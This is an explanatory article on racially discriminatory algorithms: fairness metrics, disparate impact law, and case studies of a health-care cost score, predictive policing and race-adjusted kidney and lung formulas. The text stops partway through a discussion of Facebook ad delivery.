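# Racially discriminatory algorithms and the design principles drawn from them

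## What makes an algorithm's outcomes discriminatory

An algorithm is a set of step-by-step rules for carrying out a task. Banks, employers, hospitals, courts, welfare offices and police forces use algorithms to help decide whom to lend to, hire, treat, detain or investigate. The outcomes are racially discriminatory, in the ordinary sense of the word, when they are worse for people of one race than for others without a good enough reason, even if nobody intended this.

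*Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes an early case from Britain. In the 1980s, a medical school sorted its many applicants with a program based on admission files from earlier years, when staff had chosen the students by hand. Those staff had been biased against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program reproduced their choices. It automated the school's existing bias without adding any new bias.

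### How a scoring system works

Most systems of this kind produce a score. To build a screening tool, for example, an employer starts with data on past employees. For each person, the data include inputs, which are facts from the time of application, such as work history and a test result. They also include a label, here a supervisor's rating after one year. The label is a record of the target, or what the employer wants to predict, which is whether someone does the job well. Labels can be wrong. If supervisors underrate Black employees, a model built on those ratings will repeat the mistake.

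The rating is also a proxy, a variable that stands in for another. The employer chose this one, but other proxies arise through correlation. Where neighbourhoods are segregated, a postcode carries information about race, so a model that uses postcodes can sort people partly by race even without data on their race.

Training a model means searching, by computer, for the rule that turns inputs into scores matching the labels as closely as possible. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022), in *Fairness and Machine Learning*, give the mathematics in their chapter *Classification*. Write X for the inputs and Y for the target, with Y = 1 if the outcome occurs and Y = 0 if it does not. The best possible score for a person with inputs x is

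r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with exactly those inputs for whom the outcome occurs. A real model only approximates this, because no data set holds enough people with every combination of inputs.

A score has no effect until someone sets a threshold above which the system acts, such as by inviting an applicant, flagging a claimant, or returning a photograph as a match. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best threshold is one half. If wrongly flagging a person is worse than missing one, the threshold should be higher, though the system will then miss more people. Both rules assume that acting on a prediction doesn't change the outcome, which is often false. For example, a college that predicts a student will drop out may offer help that leads the student to stay.

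### Two groups of 100 applicants

Suppose the employer scores 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B, and invites everyone above a single threshold. Normally it would never learn how the rejected applicants would have done, so suppose it hires all 200 as an experiment and checks a year later who does the job well. The figures are invented.

| | A, does the job well | A, does not | B, does the job well | B, does not |
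|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | 40 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Not invited | 10 | 40 | 16 | 54 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 40 | 60 |

Every common measure comes from dividing one number in this table by another. Below, Ŷ = 1 means the system selected (or flagged) the person, and P(a | b) means the share of people with b who also have a.

| Measure | What it is | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, P(Y = 1) | Share of the group who do the job well | 50/100 = 50% | 40/100 = 40% |
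| Selection rate, P(Ŷ = 1) | Share of the group invited | 50/100 = 50% | 30/100 = 30% |
| False positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 \| Y = 0) | Among those who do not do the job well, share invited | 10/50 = 20% | 6/60 = 10% |
| False negative rate, P(Ŷ = 0 \| Y = 1) | Among those who do the job well, share not invited | 10/50 = 20% | 16/40 = 40% |
| Positive predictive value, P(Y = 1 \| Ŷ = 1) | Among those invited, share who do the job well | 40/50 = 80% | 24/30 = 80% |
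| Accuracy, P(Ŷ = Y) | Share of the group with a right prediction | 80/100 = 80% | 78/100 = 78% |

A capable applicant from group B is twice as likely to miss out on an invitation as one from group A, even though accuracy is almost the same for both groups. The positive predictive value is identical, so an invitation is equally good evidence of ability in either group. A related property, calibration, holds when every score, not just a score above the threshold, means the same probability of ability in each group.

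Whether a false positive or a false negative harms the person depends on whether the system gives out a benefit or a penalty. In hiring, a false negative harms a qualified applicant, while a false positive benefits an unqualified one. In policing the effects are reversed, because police visit the person wrongly flagged. Moving the threshold lowers one error rate but raises the other. If a stricter threshold cut group A's invitations from 50 to 30, and 27 of those 30 people did the job well, the false positive rate would fall from 20% to 6% and the false negative rate would rise from 20% to 46%.

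### Unequal outcomes, unequal errors and unlawful discrimination

The gap between selection rates of 50% and 30% is a difference in outcomes. It does not by itself establish that the system made worse mistakes about anyone, because the two groups might differ in how many people would do the job well. The gap between false negative rates of 20% and 40% is harder to explain by such a difference, because it measures errors only among people who would do the job well.

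A measured false negative rate is only as accurate as the labels used to calculate it. Suppose supervisors wrongly marked down ten people in group B, all of whom the system had also turned away. The actual base rate in group B is then 50%, the same as in group A, and the actual false negative rate is 26 out of 50, or 52%. The employer could not detect this from its own table.

Unlawful discrimination is a third finding, which cannot be established from a table of outcomes alone because it depends on why the difference exists and whether the operator can justify it. Barocas and colleagues reduce the many statistical definitions of fairness to three that exclude one another. They hold that none of the three can support a conclusive claim of fairness, that a plainly unfair system can satisfy any one of them, and that American law does not correspond closely to them. The best-known dispute over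 which definition to prefer concerns COMPAS, a risk score that some American courts use.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

American law has two main concepts of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex. An employer would be doing this by deducting points from every Black applicant's score, or by filtering applicants by postcode to keep Black applicants out. Disparate impact means applying a neutral rule that burdens one group more than others, without adequate justification.

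The second concept goes back to the Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black workers. Although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, the Supreme Court ruled against the company. Congress wrote the concept into employment law in 1991. The US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel describes how a claim now works in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The worker must show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective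 alternative with a smaller disparity.

In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and three other federal bodies issued guidelines that include a rule of thumb for how large a disparity matters. Under this four-fifths rule, the EEOC (1978) generally treats a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the most-selected group. In the example, the ratio is 30% divided by 50%, or 60%, which is well below the 80% threshold.

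The rule is crude, and the guidelines partly allow for this. If the employer had seen only ten applicants from each group and invited five from one and three from the other, the ratio would still be 0.6, but chance could easily produce such a gap. Under the guidelines, small differences that are not statistically significant may not count as adverse impact, while a ratio above 0.8 can still count if the difference is significant in both statistical and practical terms. The ratio also depends on counting successes rather than failures. If 98% of one group and 90% of another pass a test, the ratio is 0.92, although the second group fails five times as often.

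An employer that fails the four-fifths rule can still win the case by justifying the practice. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, considers the central question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* to be whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel objects that fear of liability pushes employers to decide by race. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates did better. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that the city lacked a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate-impact case, and that throwing out the results was itself disparate treatment. The pressure on employers is real, but the case also shows that the law already limits how far they may go to avoid a disparity. The Office concluded in June 2026 that the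 guidelines are unconstitutional, and the EEOC plans to rescind them, but disparate impact remains in the statute, as the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) points out.

In European law, direct discrimination corresponds closely to disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination to disparate impact. Zuiderveen Borgesius explains that intent is irrelevant to indirect discrimination, so proving that it meant no harm does not clear an operator. The operator must instead show an objective justification, which requires a legitimate aim and means reasonably proportionate to it. He considers the looseness of this standard a weakness because it is often hard to know in advance whether a practice breaks the law.

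### Denied resources and demeaning output

Algorithms can harm people by how they portray them, as well as by denying them opportunities. In 2016 Google's image search returned many police mugshots for "three black teenagers" and pictures of happy children for "three white teenagers". Google said its results reflect what is on the web. Zuiderveen Borgesius accepts that this may be true, but notes that such results could still shape what people believe.

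Researchers often call the first kind of harm allocative and the second representational. The error rates above measure the first kind far better. Search results, for example, don't select people for anything, and often there is no true answer against which to count mistakes. Some cases involve both kinds of harm. Shams, Zowghi and Bano (2024), in *AI for All*, describe a report that Perspective, a Google tool that scores online text for toxicity, appeared to give higher scores to phrases about people who were not white, male, Christian and heterosexual. Those scores are demeaning in themselves, and a website that hid comments above some threshold would also exclude people from the discussion.

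### How cases come to light

Most people who are discriminated against by an algorithm never find out. A customer whose bank refuses a loan online sees neither the reason nor how the bank treats other groups, and the bank itself may not have checked whether it treats groups differently. The known cases were discovered in several ways, which differ in what they can establish.

Journalists can use public records to compare an algorithm's scores with what later happened to thousands of people, as reporters did with COMPAS in 2016. This lets them measure errors by group but does not reveal the formula, and they must rely on recorded outcomes such as a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. Researchers whom an operator allows to use its data can also trace a gap between groups to a particular design choice. Those without access can test the algorithm from outside. Zuiderveen Borgesius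 cites an experiment in which researchers simulated internet users, some declared male and some female, and found that Google showed the male users more advertisements for a coaching service promising large salaries, but could not tell why.

Government laboratories can measure error rates under controlled conditions, but these tests don't show what happened to any particular person. A British test found that a police face-search tool, on some settings, wrongly matched Black and Asian people more often than white people. According to The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025), police and crime commissioners said there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but that this was more by luck than design.

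Lawsuits can force the disclosure of files that no reporter could get. But they need a plaintiff who already suspects discrimination, and a settlement usually leaves the facts undecided. They also depend on someone having kept records. The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep data showing the effect of their selection procedures by race and sex, and the EEOC's plans for 2026 include dropping that requirement.

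Incident databases collect such cases. Two of the largest, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, summarise each event and link to news coverage. Shams and colleagues read all 551 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in July 2023 and 310 from AIAAIC. They judged that 189 incidents from the AI Incident Database and 144 from AIAAIC concerned diversity and inclusion. Race was the most frequent trait in both, with 78 incidents in the former and 62 in the latter.

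These counts are uncertain. Another 80 and 50 incidents had too little information to classify, and when a second researcher independently sorted the first 100, the two disagreed on 26 before discussing them. The bigger problem is that recorded incidents are not a random sample. They are recorded because someone noticed a failure and someone else wrote about it, which is more likely for a famous company's photo app than for a small lender's credit model. Nobody knows how many systems are in use either, so the databases can't be used to estimate how common discrimination is, though they are good evidence that a given kind of failure happens.

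### Data, algorithm or use

People argue about where the fault lies when an algorithm's outcomes are discriminatory. In June 2020, a tool for sharpening blurry photographs turned a recognisable picture of Barack Obama into an image of a white man. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the data. He said the tool had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Timnit Gebru, then a leader of Google's AI ethics team, disagreed with him in the acrimonious exchange that followed.

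Stinson (2022), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, argues that people disagree about whether algorithms can be biased partly because they use the word "algorithm" differently. The charge of bias sounds silly if the word means pure mathematics, but is obviously sometimes true if it means a whole system at work in society. She uses a definition between these two, a set of rules for a specific task. Alphabetical order, for example, is harmless for arranging queues at a conference desk. But in 2020 Toronto-area school boards used it to assign pupils to online classes, then ran short of teachers, and pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited two extra weeks for lessons. Correcting the data would not have helped, because the names were already accurate.

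Stinson also separates where a bias enters from who is to blame for it. Bias can enter when people choose the problem, collect the data, design the algorithm, build the model or put it to use, and identifying the stage does not show whether anyone was careless. She attributes the bias in the 2020 British A-level grades to model building. With exams cancelled, officials used a model that tied each pupil's possible grades so closely to the school's past results that a pupil at a school with no previous A* could not get one. The injustice was mainly one of class, but the same mechanism would discriminate by race wherever schools are racially segregated.

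LeCun was right that the training pictures mattered, but his Senegal example also supports the other side, because a tool that makes everybody resemble the majority in its data will fail some minority whatever pictures it is trained on. The usual goal of maximising average accuracy encourages this. If 90% of users belong to one group, a system that is right 95% of the time for them and 60% of the time for everyone else still averages 91.5%. Collecting more faces is a sensible way to correct an unrepresentative sample, but it doesn't fix an alphabetical queue or a model that accurately predicts the wrong thing.

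## Choosing what to predict: the US health-care risk score

The first decision in building a scoring system is what it should predict. A mistake here is hard to notice later because the usual tests only measure how well the system predicts the chosen target. The best-documented case is a commercial score that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), obtained the score's inputs, its predictions and the same patients' later health records, which outsiders rarely see together.

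### How the hospital used the score

High-risk care management programmes give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. Places are expensive, so there are few of them. Ideally they would go to the patients who would benefit most, but benefit is hard to estimate. Health systems therefore assume the sickest patients will benefit most and buy software to find them. The industry estimates that such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year.

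Obermeyer and colleagues studied insured primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically put them forward for the programme. It referred anyone above the 55th percentile to their own doctor, who saw some background information and considered whether the programme would help.

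Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. A count of diagnoses depends partly on how often someone sees a doctor, so the researchers also compared blood pressure readings and laboratory results. Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score. Earlier clinical studies imply that the difference in blood sugar alone corresponds to a 30% difference in death rates.

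### Why predicting cost favoured white patients

The model's inputs were insurance claims from the previous year, which included age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The designers left out race. They used total medical spending in the coming year as the label, so the model predicted spending, although hospitals read its output as a forecast of illness.

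It was a good forecast. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. Write R for the score, C for cost and H for health need, and let E(C | R, Black) be the average cost of Black patients with score R. The score was close to calibrated for cost:

E(C | R, Black) = E(C | R, white).

A programme for sick people needs the same equation to hold with H in place of C, and that one failed.

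The two equations can't both hold if one group receives less care for the same illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 a year less on average than white patients. As an invented example, suppose each condition leads to $2,000 of spending a year for a white patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, and the model predicts spending perfectly. A white patient with four conditions then scores $8,000. A Black patient with four conditions scores $6,400 and would need a fifth condition to reach $8,000. If the cut-off is $8,000, only the white patient qualifies, although the two are equally sick and the model predicted both patients' spending correctly.

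The model could do this without race as an input. A patient who had trouble getting treatment last year has fewer claims on record and will probably have trouble again. The types of claims also differed by race. Black patients had lower bills for surgery and specialists and higher bills for emergency visits and dialysis.

Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues point to poverty, which makes it harder to travel to a clinic or take time off work, and to patients' interactions with doctors. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them to a Black doctor.

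### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Black patients made up 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile of risk scores. In a simulation, the researchers compared a white patient above this cut-off with a Black patient below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The swaps raised the Black share of the group to 46.5%, the paper's headline figure.

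Both figures are shares of the patients whom the hospital would automatically put forward, so they don't mean that 46.5% of Black patients would get help, though the wording of the abstract might suggest it. The higher figure is better read as a measure of how large the disparity was than as a forecast of what a better model would achieve. The swaps relied on knowing each patient's race and later health, and nobody knows the latter when the score is due.

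### What a better target cost

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, so that they differed only in what they predicted. The first predicted total costs, the second predicted avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted how many chronic conditions would flare up. They trained the models on two-thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. The table describes the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

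| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the top group. The new target was better for finding sick people, because the top group's share of all chronic conditions rose by about two-fifths. The group's share of all spending fell by about a quarter, which would matter to an insurer forecasting its bills, but its share of avoidable costs barely fell.

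Even a hospital that cared only about saving money would have reason to stop predicting total cost. Care management works mainly by preventing the crises that put people in hospital, and it tends to increase spending on services such as primary care. The model trained on avoidable costs was the best at finding the patients who had those crises, and it also selected about 50 percent more Black patients than the total-cost model.

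Choosing patients with any of the three models still relies on the assumption that the sickest patients gain most from the programme, which the comparison doesn't test. Changing the label deals with only the first of two weaknesses that Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) list in systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future: the target may not match what the operator cares about, and even a good prediction may not lead to a good decision.

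### The company's reply and what has changed since

Optum, a division of UnitedHealth Group, sells the score under the name Impact Pro. Optum called the researchers' conclusions misleading, as Morse reported in *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*. It said they had confirmed that the model was highly predictive of cost. It added that cost was only one of many things meant to guide enrolment, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

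The claim about accuracy is true, but that accuracy is also the problem. The hospital's records suggest that doctors corrected very little. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that figure 18.3%, and a difference that small could be chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions, again among those with similar scores, would have raised it to 26.9%.

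The manufacturer had been more cooperative than its public statement suggests. Before the paper came out, the company repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost. With the same inputs and training process, this reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers hoped to build this experimental change into a later version of the product.

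Regulators reacted quickly to the study. On 25 October 2019, New York's financial services superintendent and health commissioner told UnitedHealth to stop using Impact Pro unless the company could show that it did not discriminate, according to Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019). An executive at Blue Cross Blue Shield of Massachusetts says the industry learned from the study that people who use less care do not necessarily need less.

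Cost prediction has nevertheless continued. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) reported finding the same fault in other settings, and said that in their work wrong targets caused bias far more often than unrepresentative data did. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, still predicts costs from age, sex and diagnoses when it pays private health plans (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Cost is a defensible target there because the payments are supposed to cover costs, but it becomes a problem when somebody uses such a score to ration care.

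Commercial incentives also favour targets measured in money. In KFF's *AI: Show Me the Outcomes* (2026), Toyin Ajayi, who runs the care provider Cityblock Health, estimates that about 60% of investment in health-care AI goes to billing, coding and risk adjustment. That is one executive's estimate, and her company sells care rather than billing software. None of this evidence shows how many hospitals still choose patients by predicted cost.

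### Recorded crime as a stand-in for crime

Predictive policing software forecasts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there and prevent it. But the label it is trained to predict is crime that the police know about, which also depends on where officers go and whether residents call them.

Lum and Isaac, in *To predict and serve?* (2016), used drug crime in Oakland, California, to examine the consequences. Because nobody has a record of all drug crimes, they estimated where drug users lived by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but in 2010 two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times more drug arrests than the places outside them.

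The researchers then took an algorithm published by PredPol, one of the largest American vendors, and ran it on Oakland's police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm used only the type, place and time of past crimes. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across these groups.

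They also simulated what would happen if officers found more crime wherever they patrolled more. Each time the algorithm flagged a square on the map, they added 20% to the crimes recorded there and fed the new total into later forecasts. The predicted gap between the flagged squares and the rest kept growing. Suppose that areas A and B have the same amount of drug crime, but past patrols recorded ten offences in A and five in B. The software sends officers to A, where they now record twelve, and nobody goes to B to record the offences that earlier patrols missed. The ratio in the data grows from 2 to 2.4.

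Because of this feedback loop, patrol software can make its own label less accurate the longer the police use it. In that respect the policing case is worse than the hospital one, where the cost label was wrong because of inequalities that already existed.

A national survey may misjudge drug use in Oakland. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) explains that the feedback result does not depend on the survey's estimates, because even representative data would become unrepresentative once patrols followed the forecasts. That is right, but the result does depend on the 20%, which Lum and Isaac assumed rather than measured. The loop should also be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims usually report themselves. Oakland's police never adopted the software, as Motherboard's *Minority Retort* reports, so the simulation shows what could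 have happened there.

The Markup's *Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases* (2021) later analysed predictions that PredPol had made for police departments. The software was more likely to predict a crime in areas with fewer white residents and more Black and Latino residents. The deputy police chief of Elgin, whose department had stopped using the software, likened it to "bias-by-proxy".

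PredPol has answered such criticism by saying that its algorithm uses no race data and therefore "eliminates the possibility" of the civil rights violations seen with other systems (quoted in The Markup, 2021). The hospital score used no race data either. But The Markup measured a difference in outcomes, not in errors. Crime may have been higher in some of the areas PredPol flagged, and nobody has a true count of crime to compare with the predictions.

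### How to check a target

These cases suggest a procedure, most of which appears in Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook. Before looking at the data, the reviewer identifies the decision that the score will inform and what the person making it would most want to know. In an emergency department, for example, that is which patients have a condition that can't wait. The reviewer then finds out which variable the model actually predicts. This can be difficult, because staff may know a product only as a "risk engine" and the answer may be hard to find in the vendor's promotional material.

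The next task is to list how the label departs from the real goal, and for whom. The playbook gives several examples besides health costs:

| System | Real goal | What the system predicts or records | Why the gap differs between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency triage | Finding conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources a patient will probably use | Resource use varies by race and insurance for equally urgent cases |
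| Clinic scheduling | Finding patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some groups face more obstacles to getting there |
| Preventive care | Finding new cases of a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance claim | Coding varies with the doctor, hospital and insurance |
| Knee X-rays | Measuring how severe arthritis is | The severity a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

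A list like this shows where to suspect bias, and a simple chart can test for it. The reviewer ranks people by score, divides them into bands, and plots each group's average in each band on a measure of the real goal. If the lines separate, people with the same score differ on that measure, on average, depending on their group. No single variable captures something like health, so the chart is worth repeating with several. For emergency triage, the researchers asked doctors and nurses which conditions they would not want to miss, then looked for signs of those conditions in patients' records. The existing triage index caught these conditions much more often in white patients than in Black patients.

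The last step is to train models that differ only in their target, then compare whom each model selects and how well it predicts each outcome. If two reasonable targets select very different people, as total costs and chronic conditions did, choosing between them is a policy decision. Someone accountable should make that decision, rather than default to the target whose data is easiest to use.

According to the playbook, no basic check will reveal a wrong target, because a person has to say what the right one is. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) offers a partly automated check, using a statistic that compares how easily a model can learn from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, the difference in this statistic between Black and white patients was statistically significant when the label was total cost, but not when the label was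 chronic conditions. Among lower-risk patients, the racial differences remained after the label was changed. The method can also only compare labels that someone has already thought of.

### When no better label exists

Hospitals had other labels available in their own records. The choice of label is also a problem for criminal risk scores that use arrests, because police and courts don't have a record of everyone who commits a crime.

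Sometimes an operator can collect the missing data. One organisation in the playbook wanted to offer diet and exercise programmes to diabetic patients with high blood sugar. A model trained on all patients would have treated those without a blood test as having normal results. The organisation instead trained its model only on patients with a test result, then applied it to everyone else. It planned to send home testing kits to the untested patients at highest predicted risk. The results would also show whether the predictions were right.

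If collecting the true outcome is impossible, removing some inputs may help. This goes against the common view that more data can only improve a prediction. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, work out when it is true. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded stand-in, X the inputs that stay in the model, and Z the input in question. If the model is linear in Z, removing Z reduces the average squared error on Y whenever

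E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)]

have opposite signs. In words, among people who are alike on the other inputs, Z pushes the stand-in one way and the truth the other.

Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. If where people live has little effect on whether they offend, that person probably committed fewer offences for the same number of arrests. They are therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. Adding neighbourhood to a model that predicts arrests makes it better at predicting arrests but worse at predicting crime.

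The condition is hard to check because it involves Y, which nobody can observe. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined 25,918 felony cases from a large American county, but had to simulate who would really reoffend. Removing neighbourhood from the model helped under some of their assumptions and hurt under others, so a designer still needs a defensible view of how policing affects arrests.

They could test the idea more directly on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which includes patients' later health. They compared two models that predicted cost, one with 150 inputs and one with 128, which left out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The actuarial firm Milliman also leaves past costs out of its MARA risk scores, so that heavy use of services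 caused by poor care is not counted as illness.

The playbook's last resort is to stop using the algorithm. There seems to be no better option for patrol software that relies on drug arrests, because the only way to find out how much crime the records miss is to look where the software does not send officers.

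## Deciding whether race may be an input

After choosing a target, a designer chooses the inputs. The designer can include race, leave it out, or leave it out of the model but record or estimate it to test and correct the results. Most designers leave it out, as the makers of the hospital score and the patrol software did. Medicine is the main exception. The Markup describes a review that found 13 race "corrections" in tools that doctors use to decide on treatments such as heart surgery and antibiotics for urinary infections.

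### The kidney formula

Doctors judge kidney disease by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), which is how fast the kidneys filter blood, in millilitres a minute for a standard body size. Measuring it directly is slow, so laboratories estimate it from creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood as the kidneys fail. For a patient with raised creatinine, the standard American formula from 2009 was

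eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ k)^−1.209 × 0.993^age × 1.018 (if female) × 1.159 (if Black),

where k is 0.9 mg/dL for men and 0.7 for women. The last term raised every Black patient's estimate by 15.9%. Its authors added it because Black participants in earlier studies had more creatinine on average than others with the same measured GFR. Laboratories typically printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else, as a kidney specialist recalls in HCPLive's *Rewriting Race-Based eGFR Equation Changed Kidney Transplant Access*.

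A 55-year-old man with a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL has an estimated kidney function of 18.5 without the multiplier and 21.5 with it. American patients who are not yet on dialysis start to build up waiting time for a kidney only when their estimate falls to 20 or below, so he is already building up time if he is white but has to get sicker first if he is Black. When the unadjusted estimate reaches 20, the adjusted one is still 23.2. If the adjusted figure falls by two points a year, the multiplier delays the start of a Black patient's waiting time by about 19 months.

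### What replaced it

Some hospitals responded by dropping the multiplier. *New Creatinine- and Cystatin C–Based Equations to Estimate GFR without Race* (Inker, Eneanya and colleagues, 2021) compared that approach with a new formula fitted without race, checking both against directly measured GFR in 4,050 people. The table gives the median error in each group.

| Formula | Black participants | Other participants | Gap between groups |
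|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 formula with multiplier | 3.7 too high | 0.5 too high | 3.2 |
| 2009 formula, multiplier dropped | 7.1 too low | 0.5 too high | 7.6 |
| New formula, fitted without race | 3.6 too low | 3.9 too high | 7.6 |

By this measure, removing race more than doubled the gap. Refitting the formula divided the error between the two groups without narrowing the gap. American kidney specialists adopted the new formula anyway. It gives the man in the example 19.8, just under the threshold. Inker and colleagues argue that race is a social category, that using it ignores differences within each group, and that the remaining errors are small enough for most clinical decisions.

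A Black patient whose kidney function is underestimated may get treatment earlier, but may also be refused a drug that is unsafe for people with weak kidneys. Other patients may be diagnosed too late if their kidney function is overestimated. The validation data also include few Black participants in the range where transplant decisions are made. Only 14 of the 579 had a measured GFR below 30.

Measuring a second substance, cystatin C, avoids most of this trade-off. The kidneys also clear it from the blood, but its level differs much less by race at a given GFR. Formulas that combined it with creatinine and left out race had a smaller gap between the two groups than the new creatinine formula, and put more than 90% of estimates within 30% of the measured value in both. Race had been a proxy for something that creatinine alone could not capture. However, many laboratories do not offer the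 cystatin C test quickly or cheaply.

### Giving back waiting time

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant waiting list, banned race-based formulas in July 2022. The ban did not restore the waiting time that patients had already lost, so in January 2023 OPTN began requiring hospitals to look for Black candidates whom the old formula had delayed, as set out in its *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*. A hospital must document a date on which the candidate's estimated kidney function was above 20 with the race multiplier but 20 or below without it. The candidate's waiting time then starts from that date, according to SRTR (2024), the registry that analyses transplant data.

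More than 21,000 candidates had gained time by June 2025. The Root reports that the median gain was 1.7 years, in a system where the average wait is three to five years. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy Associated with Increased Kidney Transplants for Black Patients* reports that the change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. That study compared transplant rates before and after the policy, so other changes in the same years could explain part of the increase.

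The correction reached only people already on the list. It did not help patients whom the estimate had made look too healthy for their doctors to refer. Hospitals also needed to know which candidates were Black to make the correction, so it depended on the same racial records as the original formula.

### Lung-function tests

In a lung-function test, a patient blows into a machine and a doctor compares the volume with what is expected for someone of that age, sex and height. For decades the expected volume also depended on race, and was lower for Black patients. Suppose a man blows 3.0 litres, and the tables expect 4.0 litres from a white man of his build and 3.4 from a Black man. The same breath is then 75% of normal for one and 88% for the other, so the Black man's lungs look healthier. (These figures are invented.)

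In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended a single set of expected lung-function values for everyone. *Implications of Race Adjustment in Lung-Function Equations* (Diao et al., 2024) estimated that in the United States this change would raise diagnoses of one broad type of lung impairment by 141% among Black people and lower them by 69% among white people. Annual disability payments would rise by more than $1 billion for Black veterans and fall by about $0.5 billion for white veterans.

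Not every newly diagnosed Black patient benefits, because a worse test result can disqualify someone from firefighting or lead a surgeon to decide against removing part of a lung to treat cancer. But the old and new equations were about equally good at predicting symptoms, use of health care and death. Including race therefore barely improved predictions of how patients would fare, while it shifted a great deal of money and treatment between groups.

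### Why leaving race out may not remove it

Many inputs carry a little information about race, and a model can combine them. Start from a population that is 12% Black, which is odds of 0.12 to 0.88, or about 0.14. Each clue multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio:

new odds = old odds × P(clue | Black) ÷ P(clue | not Black).

Suppose someone has five traits, each twice as common among Black people as among others, and suppose the traits are independent within each group. Together, they raise the odds that the person is Black by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, to about 4.4, a probability of 81%. A reviewer reading the list of inputs wouldn't see any one of the five as a stand-in for race. The traits can jointly stand in for race even if the designer doesn't intend it and the model never explicitly predicts anyone's race. Training keeps whatever combination of inputs helps predict the target, and if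 the target differs by race, that combination will often track race.

Facebook's advertising shows how much outcomes can differ by race when nobody has asked for a difference. An advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook then decides who in that audience sees the advertisement. It runs an auction for each space on a user's screen, in which a bid counts for more if the company predicts that the user will click. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on their own advertisements to see which users Facebook would show them to.

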